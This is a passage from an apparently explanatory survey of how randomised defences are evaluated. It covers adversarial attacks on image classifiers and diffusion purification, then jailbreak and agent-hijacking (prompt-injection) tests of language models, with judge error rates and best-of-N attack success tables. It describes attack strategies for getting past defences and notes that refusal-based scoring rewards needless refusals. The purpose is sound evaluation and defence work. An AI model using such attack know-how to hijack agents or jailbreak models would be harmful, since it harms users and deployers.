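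An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging the scores from several queries on the same picture, which is EOT applied to scores. With a fixed query budget, this leaves fewer steps for the search. The table shows the robust accuracy of a VGG19 network with random features on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Total queries | No averaging | 5 draws averaged | 10 draws averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1,000 | 61.0% | 53.0% | 46.7% |
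| Square | 5,000 | | 45.5% | |
| Square | 10,000 | 58.4% | | 23.1% |
| NES | 1,000 | 92.2% | 94.8% | 94.5% |
| NES | 5,000 | | 88.4% | |
| NES | 10,000 | 77.9% | | 86.0% |

Increasing Square Attack's budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries lowered accuracy by less than 3 points without averaging, but by about 24 points when the attack averaged ten draws. An evaluator who increased only the number of queries would have concluded that the attack had reached its limit. Averaging made NES weaker at both budgets, probably because NES already combines about 60 queries in each step. Repeating each of them ten times raises that to about 600, so 1,000 queries allow fewer than two steps. Evaluators should try several ways of dividing the budget between repeated and new queries.

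The choice of attack mattered just as much. RayS, which sees only labels, cut the accuracy of a VGG19 with random features to 15.4%. Square Attack cut it only to 62.8% on another such model with nearly the same accuracy when not under attack. The defence disrupted Square Attack's search much more than RayS's.

### Noise only when the network is unsure

Random noise also causes errors on ordinary pictures. To reduce these errors, *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) switches a defence on only when the network's confidence is below a threshold. The network is confident about most ordinary pictures, so the defence stays off for them. Label-only attacks trigger it because they have to explore the decision boundary, where confidence is low.

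They ran PopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 with 20,000 queries per picture. With strong input noise on every query, the network was 65% accurate on unaltered pictures and 60% accurate under attack. With somewhat weaker noise, used only when confidence was below 80%, the figures were 94% and 59%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures improved greatly, but the evidence about robustness is weak. Each figure for accuracy under attack comes from 100 pictures, so its 95% margin is about 10 points. The network with no defence scored 47% under attack in one set of tests and 41% in another.

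On ImageNet, the undefended network kept 97% accuracy after 40,000 queries, so the attack barely worked even without noise. Adding noise to every query lowered robust accuracy to 91% at one noise level. Zimmer and colleagues explain that, with so many classes, noise can flip labels more easily and help the attacker.

They score the pictures the attack returns at the end, not the wrong answers that occur during the search. They do not state how many draws each picture gets or whether those draws are fresh. If each picture gets only one draw, some recorded successes may be random label flips.

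### Random scores with a fixed label

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, randomise only the scores. For every query, their defence multiplies all the network's raw scores, or logits, by one random positive number $m$, drawn for example from between 0.5 and 1,000. If two classes had probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, their new ratio is

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

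With two classes at 75% and 25%, an $m$ of 0.5 gives 63% and 37%, while an $m$ of 10 gives nearly 100% and 0%. The order of the classes never changes, so the label stays the same. A picture that gets a wrong label once will always get it, so both ways of counting give the same result.

Unlike Random Logit Scaling, the other random defences in the paper's comparison change labels. The paper does not state whether final pictures were scored again on fresh draws. Most of its attack programs come from *BlackboxBench* (2023), a public library of attacks. If those programs stop at the first wrong label, chance errors will have inflated the attack success rates for those other defences only.

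On CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 43% of pictures against the widest scaling range, compared with 66% to 90% against the other random defences and 100% against the undefended network. Successful attacks took 92 queries on average, fewer than the 115 needed without a defence, but the 92-query average excludes failed attacks. If each failed attack used its full 10,000 queries, the attacker used about 13,300 queries per success.

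Dashtbani and colleagues also tested averaging. The table gives attack success rates for Square Attack.

| Draws averaged per step | Scaling from 0.5 to 10 | Scaling from 0.5 to 1,000 | Random features | Weak input noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 36.3% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 41.2% | 66.8% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 42.5% | 71.6% | 82.7% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 75.7% | 84.9% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 70.1% | 86.6% | 92.8% |
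| 100 | 74.1% | 73.2% | 83.9% | 83.7% |

The first three rows allow 1,000 steps on each of 2,000 pictures, so the budget grows from 1,000 queries to 10,000. The last three rows use 1,000 pictures. If the paper's general limit of 10,000 queries applies to them, averaging 100 draws leaves only 100 steps, which would explain why success against input noise falls at the end.

In a separate test, increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the success rate against the widest scaling range only from 44.5% to 46.2%. The 75.7% success rate with 25 draws suggests that the ordinary search had got stuck, although Dashtbani and colleagues took the small increase as a sign of genuine robustness.

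Averaging may not even be necessary. Let $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ be the highest and third-highest logits. The ratio

$$\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

stays the same when every logit is multiplied by $m$, and it falls below zero exactly when the label is wrong. Croce and Hein built a loss of this form into AutoAttack in 2020. Since Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, an attacker could compute the ratio from a single query and see the same value as on the undefended network. Their adaptive tests used averaging instead. They acknowledge that the defence has little effect on label-only attacks and offers no certificate.

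### An attacker who has the model

A defence can resist query-based attacks by hiding how a picture should change to fool the network, but an attacker with the network's weights can compute that direction. Random Logit Scaling gives no protection against such an attacker, because multiplying the logits by a positive number leaves the sign of the margin's gradient unchanged, and PGD uses only the sign. If a defence switches on only at low confidence, an attacker with the model can look for a wrong answer above the threshold, where the defence is off.

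Random features also gave much less protection against white-box attacks than against query-only attacks. With a perturbation limit of 0.03, PGD reduced VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.1% with the defence and 3.7% without it. Square Attack, which uses only queries, left the defended network at 58.4% even with a larger limit of 0.05. PGD reduced ViT's accuracy to 26.0% with the defence and 1.7% without it. Nguyen and colleagues do not mention averaging the gradients in this test, so a stronger attack might lower the defended figures further.

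An attacker without the weights can sometimes train a substitute network, run PGD on it and send only the finished image to the real system. Noise in the real system's answers cannot mislead the PGD search. Nguyen and colleagues left such attacks out of their tests.

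## Why has one defence been given robust accuracies from 71% down to 17%?

In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure classified 70.64% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Later teams reported figures as low as 17.19% for the same defence and limit. These teams used better attacks, but some also scored the defence more strictly, and the lowest figures reflect both changes.

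### The published figures

Most evaluations put DiffPure in front of WideResNet-28-10 or the larger WideResNet-70-16. They also computed gradients in different ways. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. This takes little memory, but numerical errors in the solver can make the gradient inaccurate. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) computed gradients through a surrogate that purified the picture in 20 large steps, few enough to keep in memory. It still scored the finished picture with the usual 100 small steps. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) computed exact gradients through all the steps, as did the other later papers in the table.

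| Evaluation | Network | Pictures | Gradients | Steps × draws per step | Picture scored | Scoring rule | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 28-10 | 512 | Adjoint | AutoAttack | First to fail one draw | 1 draw | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 28-10 | 512 | Surrogate | 200 × 20 | Final | 1 draw | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 70-16 | 512 | Surrogate | 200 × 20 | Final | 1 draw | 51.13% |
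| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Probably 70-16 | 512 | Exact | 200 × 20 | Final | 1 draw | 45.83% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 28-10 | 1,024 | Exact | AutoAttack, original | First to fail one draw | 1 draw | 62.11% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 28-10 | 1,024 | Exact | AutoAttack, corrected | Worst over 20 draws | Disputed | 56.25% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 28-10 | 1,024 | Exact | 200 × 20 | Final | 1 draw | 48.93% |
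| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | 28-10 | 256 | Exact | 10 × 128 | Final | 1 draw | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | 28-10 | 256 | Exact | 20 × 10 | Final | Any error in 20 draws | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | 70-16 | 256 | Exact | 100 × 10 | Stops at success | Any error in 10 draws, at every step | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | 70-16 | 256 | Exact | 100 × 10 | Stops at success | Majority of 10 draws | 39.45% |
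| Du and colleagues, 2026 | 28-10 | 510 | Exact | 100 × 20 | Highest loss | Average of 50 draws | 42.75% |

The choice of network alone changes robust accuracy by about four points. Lee and Kim's figure is 4.3 points higher with the larger network, and so is Kassis and colleagues' figure when a single error in 20 draws counts as a failure (35.16% instead of 30.86%). Li and colleagues probably used the larger network too, because they compare their result with the 51.13% that Lee and Kim obtained with it.

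Robust accuracy measured with one draw on the smaller network has barely changed since 2023. Lee and Kim found 46.84%, Liu and colleagues found 48.93% with their longest attack, and Kassis and colleagues found 48.05%. Du and colleagues found 45.69% when they scored their saved pictures once. With 256 to 1,024 pictures per test, the 95% margins are about 3 to 6 points, so all four results are compatible with a true value near 47%. When Li and colleagues doubled either the steps or the draws in their attack, the accuracy stayed between 45.6% and 46.2%. The fall from 71% to the high forties therefore came from stronger attacks, while most of the lower figures used a different scoring rule.

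### How much did better gradients matter?

In the cleanest comparison, Lee and Kim ran the same PGD attack on the same network with adjoint gradients and with surrogate gradients. Robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate, a difference of 27.5 points. They also compared the adjoint method with exact gradients, using a version of DiffPure that adds no noise while it cleans the image and needs only ten steps, so that exact gradients fit in memory. Robust accuracy was then 70.47% with the adjoint method and 35.96% with exact gradients.

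The adjoint method's results also vary from team to team. When Du and colleagues reran it and scored the pictures with their own program, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 88.33% with one draw, only five points below its accuracy without an attack. They describe this as a test on 100 pictures, but the percentages are consistent with 60.

Moving from surrogate to exact gradients has a smaller effect. On the version of DiffPure with less noise, a surrogate with larger steps left 36.41% robust accuracy, almost the same as exact gradients. On the larger network, with a vote over ten draws, Kassis and colleagues found 43.75% with the surrogate and 39.45% with exact gradients, a difference of 11 pictures out of 256. Du and colleagues found a gap of about seven points with one draw per picture, but accuracy without an attack was 80.00% in their surrogate test and 88.82% in their exact test, so the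 two tests used different purifiers. A surrogate that is too coarse can also weaken the attack. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 50.12% when the surrogate took ten steps and 62.93% when it took four.

Li and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 45.83%, which is 5.3 points below Lee and Kim's 51.13%, although both teams used the same number of steps and draws and probably the same network. The teams sampled their 512 pictures separately, so chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

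Good gradients help less if the attack keeps the wrong image. When Lee and Kim used their surrogate gradients with AutoAttack instead of PGD, DiffPure's robust accuracy was still 63.60%. The flaw in how AutoAttack chose its final image probably explains part of the gap between the two attacks' results, although the comparison is not clean because AutoAttack ran for 100 steps and PGD for 200. Correcting that flaw without changing the gradients lowered Liu and colleagues' own figure by six points.

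Better gradients also removed most of the apparent advantage of attacks designed for purification defences. Kassis and colleagues rebuilt DiffAttack and DiffHammer with their own gradient code and compared them with standard AutoAttack. Under majority voting, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 39.45% against both DiffAttack and AutoAttack, and 38.28% against DiffHammer, a difference of three images.

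### How much did the scoring rule matter?

Kassis and colleagues also attacked DiffPure with BPDA, a crude method that runs the purifier normally but replaces it with a simple approximation when computing the gradient. They scored both attacks in two ways, and all four results use the same network, data set and limit of 100 steps.

| Gradients | Majority of 10 draws | Any error in 10 draws, at every step |
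|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 72.27% | 32.81% |
| Exact | 39.45% | 17.19% |

The highest and lowest figures in this small table are close to the highest and lowest robust accuracies reported for DiffPure. Within a column, only the gradients differ. Exact gradients lower accuracy by 33 points under the vote but by only 16 when any error counts, because the weaker attack has then already broken many of the pictures. The part of the total 55-point fall due to gradients therefore depends on the order of the changes. It is 33 points if the gradients are changed first and 16 if the scoring is changed first.

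The rows don't cleanly isolate the effect of the scoring rule. The attack stops when it meets the condition for success, so changing the rule also changes which picture the search returns. Wang and colleagues' DiffHammer results avoid most of this problem. In them, DiffPure scored 20 points lower over ten draws than on single draws, close to the 22-point gap between Kassis and colleagues' two results with exact gradients.

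No such pair exists for the other drops in Kassis and colleagues' series. Between the 48.05% and 30.86% results, the attack went from 10 steps to 20, the draws behind each gradient fell from 128 to 10, and the scoring went from one draw to 20. Between the 30.86% and 17.19% results, the network changed as well. With the network held fixed, accuracy falls from 35.16% to 17.19%, but the attack still went from 20 steps to 100, and the scoring went from 20 draws on the final picture to as many as 1,000 during the search.

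Kassis and colleagues conclude that robustness keeps falling as the number of draws grows, but their results for DiffPure level off. When any error counted as a success for the attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.19% with ten draws per step and 17.58% with 128, a difference of one picture. The pictures that survived ten draws per step seem to have had a very low error rate, since increasing the draws to 128 and averaging the gradient over that many broke no more of them.

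Three tests of voting seem to conflict. Kassis and colleagues found that larger votes raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 35.16% with one draw to 47.72% with 128. Lee and Kim found that combining several purifications raised accuracy without an attack but left robust accuracy about the same. Du and colleagues' test was the only one of the three that changed just the scoring, and averaging 50 draws on the same saved pictures lowered accuracy by three points.

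The stopping rule may explain the disagreement. Suppose the defence classifies a picture correctly on 80% of draws throughout a search of 100 steps. If the program checks one draw at each step, it will almost certainly record a success. If it instead checks a vote over ten draws, and a success requires at least six wrong answers, it will record one in 47% of searches. With a vote over 128 draws, it will almost never record one. Larger votes would then raise the measured robust accuracy by preventing lucky successes during the search, even if they gave no protection against the finished picture.

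### What did the corrected AutoAttack count?

Kassis and colleagues present their 30.86% as an improvement of 25.39 points on Liu and colleagues' 56.25% under the same protocol. They take that protocol to count an attack as successful if the defence makes an error in any of 20 draws. However, Liu and colleagues describe the 20 draws only as a way to choose the picture, and do not state how many draws they used for the final score.

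The numbers support Liu and colleagues' description. Their corrected AutoAttack left DiffPure with 56.25% robust accuracy, and their PGD attack, which had no 20-draw rule, left it with 55.96%. If one error in 20 draws had counted as a success, DiffPure should have scored far lower under AutoAttack than under a PGD attack of similar strength, because it often misclassifies even unaltered pictures at least once in 20 draws.

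Kassis and colleagues make the same comparison for GDMP, the purifier that uses the original picture as a guide. They report 10.55% for their own attack and list 40.97% as Liu and colleagues' result under the corrected AutoAttack. But Liu and colleagues' paper gives 40.97% as the result under PGD and does not test GDMP with the corrected AutoAttack, so at least in this case, the two figures come from different protocols.

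A fairer comparison for DiffPure uses one draw on both sides. Kassis and colleagues' result is then 48.05%, 14 points below the 62.11% from the uncorrected AutoAttack, and they take this gap as a sign of errors in Liu and colleagues' gradients. But Liu and colleagues reached 48.93% with their own gradients and a longer attack, so the gap is poor evidence of faulty gradient code. Kassis and colleagues did, however, need fewer gradients per picture to reach about the same level.

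### ImageNet and MimicDiffusion

Kassis and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255 and eight draws for scoring. DeiT-S is a transformer, unlike the WideResNets.

| Defence and network | No attack, 1 draw | Majority of 8 draws | Any error in 8 draws, at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 74.2% | 29.7% | 12.1% |
| DiffPure, DeiT-S | 73.6% | 32.8% | 21.1% |
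| GDMP, DeiT-S | 69.1% | 32.8% | 20.7% |

The robust accuracies reported for DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2 fell much as they did on CIFAR-10. Nie and colleagues reported 44.39%. Du and colleagues tested only 100 pictures and found 33% with exact gradients and one draw per picture, and 34% with the average of 50 draws. The vote gives a similar figure, and accuracy falls to 12.1% only when a single error is enough to count as a failure.

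The largest correction concerns MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture entirely from noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its developers claimed a robust accuracy of about 92% on CIFAR-10 with either WideResNet. Because the guidance is itself a gradient, an attack needs second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original evaluation left them out and so had no meaningful gradient to follow.

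Under an attack that restored the missing derivatives, with 128 draws for scoring, MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy by majority vote was 25.78% on the smaller network and 27.73% on the larger one. When a single wrong draw counted as a failure, it was 2.73% and 4.3%. Most of the fall must come from the better attack, because a majority vote doesn't penalise an occasional wrong draw. The further drop of about 23 points comes from the stricter rule, though part of it may come from repetition alone.

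Kassis and colleagues also used smooth, low-frequency alterations to defeat voting. They limited the alterations by a measure of visual similarity instead of a cap on each pixel, and DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet.

### Does purification offer real protection?

Kassis and colleagues conclude that current purification is not a viable defence. They argue that an attack with correct gradients steers the diffusion model itself into producing pictures that the classifier gets wrong. This challenges the usual argument for purification, which is that the diffusion model removes the attacker's changes by pulling any picture back towards natural ones. They still see some promise in purifiers whose random process stays hidden from the attacker.

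Liu and colleagues think training can make DiffPure better at removing an attacker's changes. When they trained the diffusion model on altered pictures, DiffPure's robust accuracy under their longest attack rose from 48.93% to 55.76%. Li and colleagues are more optimistic about purification. They argue that it is especially useful against unfamiliar attacks, where adversarial training often fails, and that it needs no retraining of the classifier. Their purifier, ADBM, is trained to turn noisy attacked pictures back into the originals, and its robust accuracy averaged 4.4 points higher than DiffPure's.

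Lee and Kim improved DiffPure by purifying each picture eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and combining ten such runs. This raised robust accuracy on the smaller network from 46.84% to 55.82%, still below the 66.01% that an adversarially trained network of the same size kept under PGD. Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network lowered its robust accuracy, in one case from 69.03% to 58.24%.

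DiffPure partly protects the classifier against attacks within the standard pixel limit. Without it, Liu and colleagues' network had 0% accuracy under attack. But adversarial training protects better, and DiffPure's advantage over no defence shrinks quickly when the attacker can try again. The main argument for purification is that it protects against attacks nobody prepared for, and the low-frequency attack weakens that argument. The attack doesn't favour adversarial training either, because DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier had only 0.78% accuracy against it.

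## Do the same errors arise when language models are tested?

A language model normally chooses each next word at random, so it is nondeterministic by design, and its evaluators face the same decisions about repeated tries and abstentions. In a jailbreak test, they check whether an attack makes the model give help it would otherwise refuse. In a hijacking test, they check whether an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads.

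Testing language models also adds a source of error. A picture of a ship has a known label, but a language model's response has to be classified as harmful or not. In large tests a second model, called the judge, usually does this, and it sometimes misclassifies responses.

### Refusals as abstentions

A response in a jailbreak test can be a refusal, harmful help, or something else, such as garbled text. A refusal corresponds to an abstention, and evaluators count it as a success for the defence, as the safe rule does for classifiers. Because that rule rewards needless refusals, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a new model, also measures how helpful the model is on legitimate requests.

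Hijacking tests have a similar gap. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, counts an agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. An agent that gives up on all work therefore passes, even though its user gets nothing done.

A judge that only looks for refusals counts responses that are neither refusals nor harmful as successful attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges on 50 harmful requests and three models. The simplest judge, keyword matching, counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. It gave one family of attacks a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following detailed scoring instructions gave the same attacks 2.7%. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final responses merely restated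 the request in English.

### Success within k tries

Let $p_i$ be the probability that one response to prompt $i$ is a success for the attacker. If the responses are independent, the share of $S$ prompts that succeed at least once in $k$ tries has the expected value

$$A_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

This is 100% minus N-try robustness with $N = k$ and refusals counted as safe, so evaluators can use the same unbiased estimator.

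Success rates for different numbers of tries ($k$) measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack's rate was based on 392 responses to each request, and the established attack's on only one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates do not show which attack is better.

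The same problem affects comparisons between attacks and unaltered requests. In an earlier study, attacks had about 50 tries per request, and the best attack had a success rate of 88% on the model Llama 2 7B. The baseline, unaltered requests with one try each, had a success rate of 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 tries, 83% of them succeeded. The researchers also used a different judge and an unusually random sampler setting, so repetition may not explain the whole rise.

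How fast $A_k$ grows depends on how the success probabilities vary from prompt to prompt. The table compares four cases with the same success rate on one try. The third is a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 4.5, which gives many prompts a success probability close to zero.

| Success probability per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | Tries needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every prompt | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 22 |
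| Spread evenly from 0 to 20% | 10% | 58% | 95% | 49 |
| Many prompts close to zero | 10% | 45% | 80% | about 420 |
| 100% on a tenth of the prompts, 0 on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | never |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the shape of these curves. On any one prompt, the chance that every try fails is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially. If $f(p)$ is the density of success probabilities across prompts, the average share of prompts still unbroken is

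$$1 - A_k = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp.$$

After many tries, the only prompts still unbroken have a very small $p$, so they determine the rest of the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the unbroken share falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$ exactly when $f(p)$ is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero. In the table, $b$ is 1 for the even spread and 0.5 for the row below it. Multiplying the number of tries by ten therefore cuts the unbroken share to about a tenth in the first case and about a third in the second.

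They checked this on earlier data from attacks with 159 harmful prompts. For versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, the average across prompts followed such a power law even though each prompt followed an exponential. Llama 3 8B was the exception because every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of tries. It therefore lacked the group of very resistant prompts that produces a power law, and its curve rose faster.

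An evaluator can use the distribution to forecast results for a larger $k$. In simulations with a known exponent, fitting the distribution first produced about a tenth as much error as fitting the curve directly. The forecast still relies on an assumption about the distribution's shape near zero, where data are scarce. A prompt that fails 100 times in a row might have a $p$ of zero, but a prompt with a $p$ of 1% would also do so 37% of the time.

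*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes reporting the number of tries needed to reach a chosen success rate, as in the last column of the table. The first three cases differ clearly on this measure but not at all on the one-try rate.

### A judge that is wrong once in a hundred

Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags each response with probability $f$. If the evaluator counts an attack as successful when the judge flags any of $k$ responses, and the judge's errors are independent, the probability of a false success is

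$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If the judge's error rate is $f = 1\%$ and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 responses is 63%. The same calculation applies to a search that stops at the first misclassification, with the classifier's error rate in place of the judge's.

False flags also swamp rare real successes. If a response is harmful with probability $p$ and the judge recognises a harmful response with probability $t$, it flags a response with probability

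$$q = t\,p + f(1-p).$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.1%, $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 1%. Then $q$ is about 1.1%, and only 8% of flagged responses are harmful. In 100 tries, there is a 67% chance that the judge flags at least one response, but only a 10% chance that the model produces a harmful one.

Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly across requests. If a judge's 1% false-flag rate came entirely from a few requests whose harmless answers look suspicious, repeated tries would add few false successes. The evaluator therefore needs to know how the judge's error rate varies between requests, as well as its average.

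Nguyen, Menon and colleagues showed how far judges can diverge after many tries. They sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times without an attack. In the main test, which used one response per request, all three judges had given a success rate of 0% for this model.

| Judge | Requests with a success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with scoring instructions | 50% |
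| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

The manual figure is based on one reader's own criteria, so it is only a rough check. It suggests that most of the rise from 0% to 50% was real, but that at least half of the keyword-matching figure was not.

### What people found when they read the flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human readers on a larger scale. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT screened the outputs, and people then read 6,642 of the responses it had flagged as harmful. They rated each response from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. The ratings measured willingness to comply, not whether the instructions would work. The researchers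 labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label the other 4,272. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with 95% of the hired readers' decisions.

Only 1,437 (22%) of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful, so most of its flags in this collection were false. That share depends on how many responses each attack contributed. The paper evidently swapped the percentages, printing 78% beside the 1,437 harmful responses and 22% beside the 5,205 harmless ones.

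The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, was right on as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered requests and on up to 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the threshold for flagging a response would not have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one, depending on the attack used on Llama 3.1 8B.

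A panel of judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy could be as low as 17%. Average accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 requests on which the judges did best. Some of that gain may be luck, since the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy on them.

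The title's comparison with a coin flip applies only to responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. That selection excludes plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. If 9,800 of 10,000 responses are plain refusals, a judge that gets all of those right and half of the other 200 is 99% accurate overall. Its 1% error rate can still produce a false success in 63% of cases after 100 tries.

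The researchers corrected the reported success rates by multiplying each one by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that were right. The corrected rates appear only in charts, but according to the text, Best-of-N, an attack that may sample up to 10,000 responses per request, would have ranked first on the uncorrected figures and ranked last after the correction.

This correction can only lower a success rate, because nobody read the responses that StrongREJECT had passed as safe to count the harmful ones it missed. It also uses the chance that a single flagged response is harmful, rather than the chance that at least one of the $k$ responses is. In the earlier example, multiplying 67% by the 8% precision gives about 5.5%, but the model produces at least one harmful response within 100 tries 10% of the time. Best-of-N's low corrected rate therefore doesn't prove that it was the weakest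 attack.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has an independent 22% chance of being right, ten flags will include at least one harmful response 92% of the time. But if the model never gives a harmful answer to that request, all ten flags are false. More flags help only if a person or a judge with different weaknesses then checks the responses.

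### Asking the judge again

Many judges are sampled language models, so they can give different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge called the response harmful on every one of several runs. Going from one verdict to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For one attack, it fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge's randomness switched off, ten verdicts gave the same score as one, so that randomness had caused the entire fall.

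Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates success, but requiring the judge to call a response harmful ten times out of ten makes the test stricter without making it more accurate. A judge that recognises a truly harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. A majority vote would reduce the noise without favouring either verdict. Neither method corrects a judge that is consistently wrong, and repeating the verdict doesn't show whether the model would produce the same response again.

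Consistent errors can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second, the measured rate is 46%. Evaluators therefore need to measure false flags and misses separately for each model and attack.

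Even a perfect judge can't make up for badly chosen requests. In the study behind the 160 requests, ten requests were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of them would clearly break the rules, answering seven might, and answering the other two would not.

### One attempt and many in official reports

Government and company tests of hijacking often give results for several attempts. CAISI tried five malicious tasks on an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. The table adds results for later models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, the Opus 4.7 figures from Anthropic's engineering blog, and the last two rows from Anthropic's July 2026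 system card for Opus 5. The final column shows the expected success rate over repeated attempts if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 80% in 25 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, security firm's benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Same | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
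| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, agent benchmark | about 0.1% | 5–6% in 100 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are always below those in the last column, as expected if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Rows from different tests can't be used to rank the models, because the attacks and scenarios differ. With the added safeguards, Opus 4.6's rate after 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%.

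The Opus 5 card also shows why a success rate per attempt is not enough. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each scenario. In coding, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In computer use, 0.54% succeeded, but all of the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt in a setting had been equally likely to succeed, about 27 coding scenarios and nine computer-use scenarios would have had at least one success.

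Counting by scenario instead of by attempt can change which of two models looks more resistant to attack. With added safeguards in coding, attacks on Opus 5 with extended reasoning succeeded twice as often per attempt as attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 (0.18% against 0.09%), but they succeeded in four of the 40 scenarios, compared with five for Sonnet 5. A difference of one scenario could easily be chance. Anthropic notes that its attacker had trained on the same scenarios and that real attackers seldom get so many attempts.

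Some of these tests avoid the language-model judge. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks whether the malicious action took place. With the strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, each attempted ten times. Ten attempts are too few to rule out a low success rate, however, since a scenario in which 1% of attempts succeed would show no successes about 90% of the time.

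Other developers have published less about repetition. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single injection score for GPT-5.5 and that Google published none for Gemini 3. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra plots jailbreak results against the number of attempts, and counts the model as safe only if every attempt fails. For indirect injection, the same card gives the model's average rate of resistance per query, which rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79%. If the remaining failures were spread evenly across scenarios, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. If they all came from a few scenarios, the model would withstand any number of attempts in most of the others.

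## What can a bound on robust accuracy claim?

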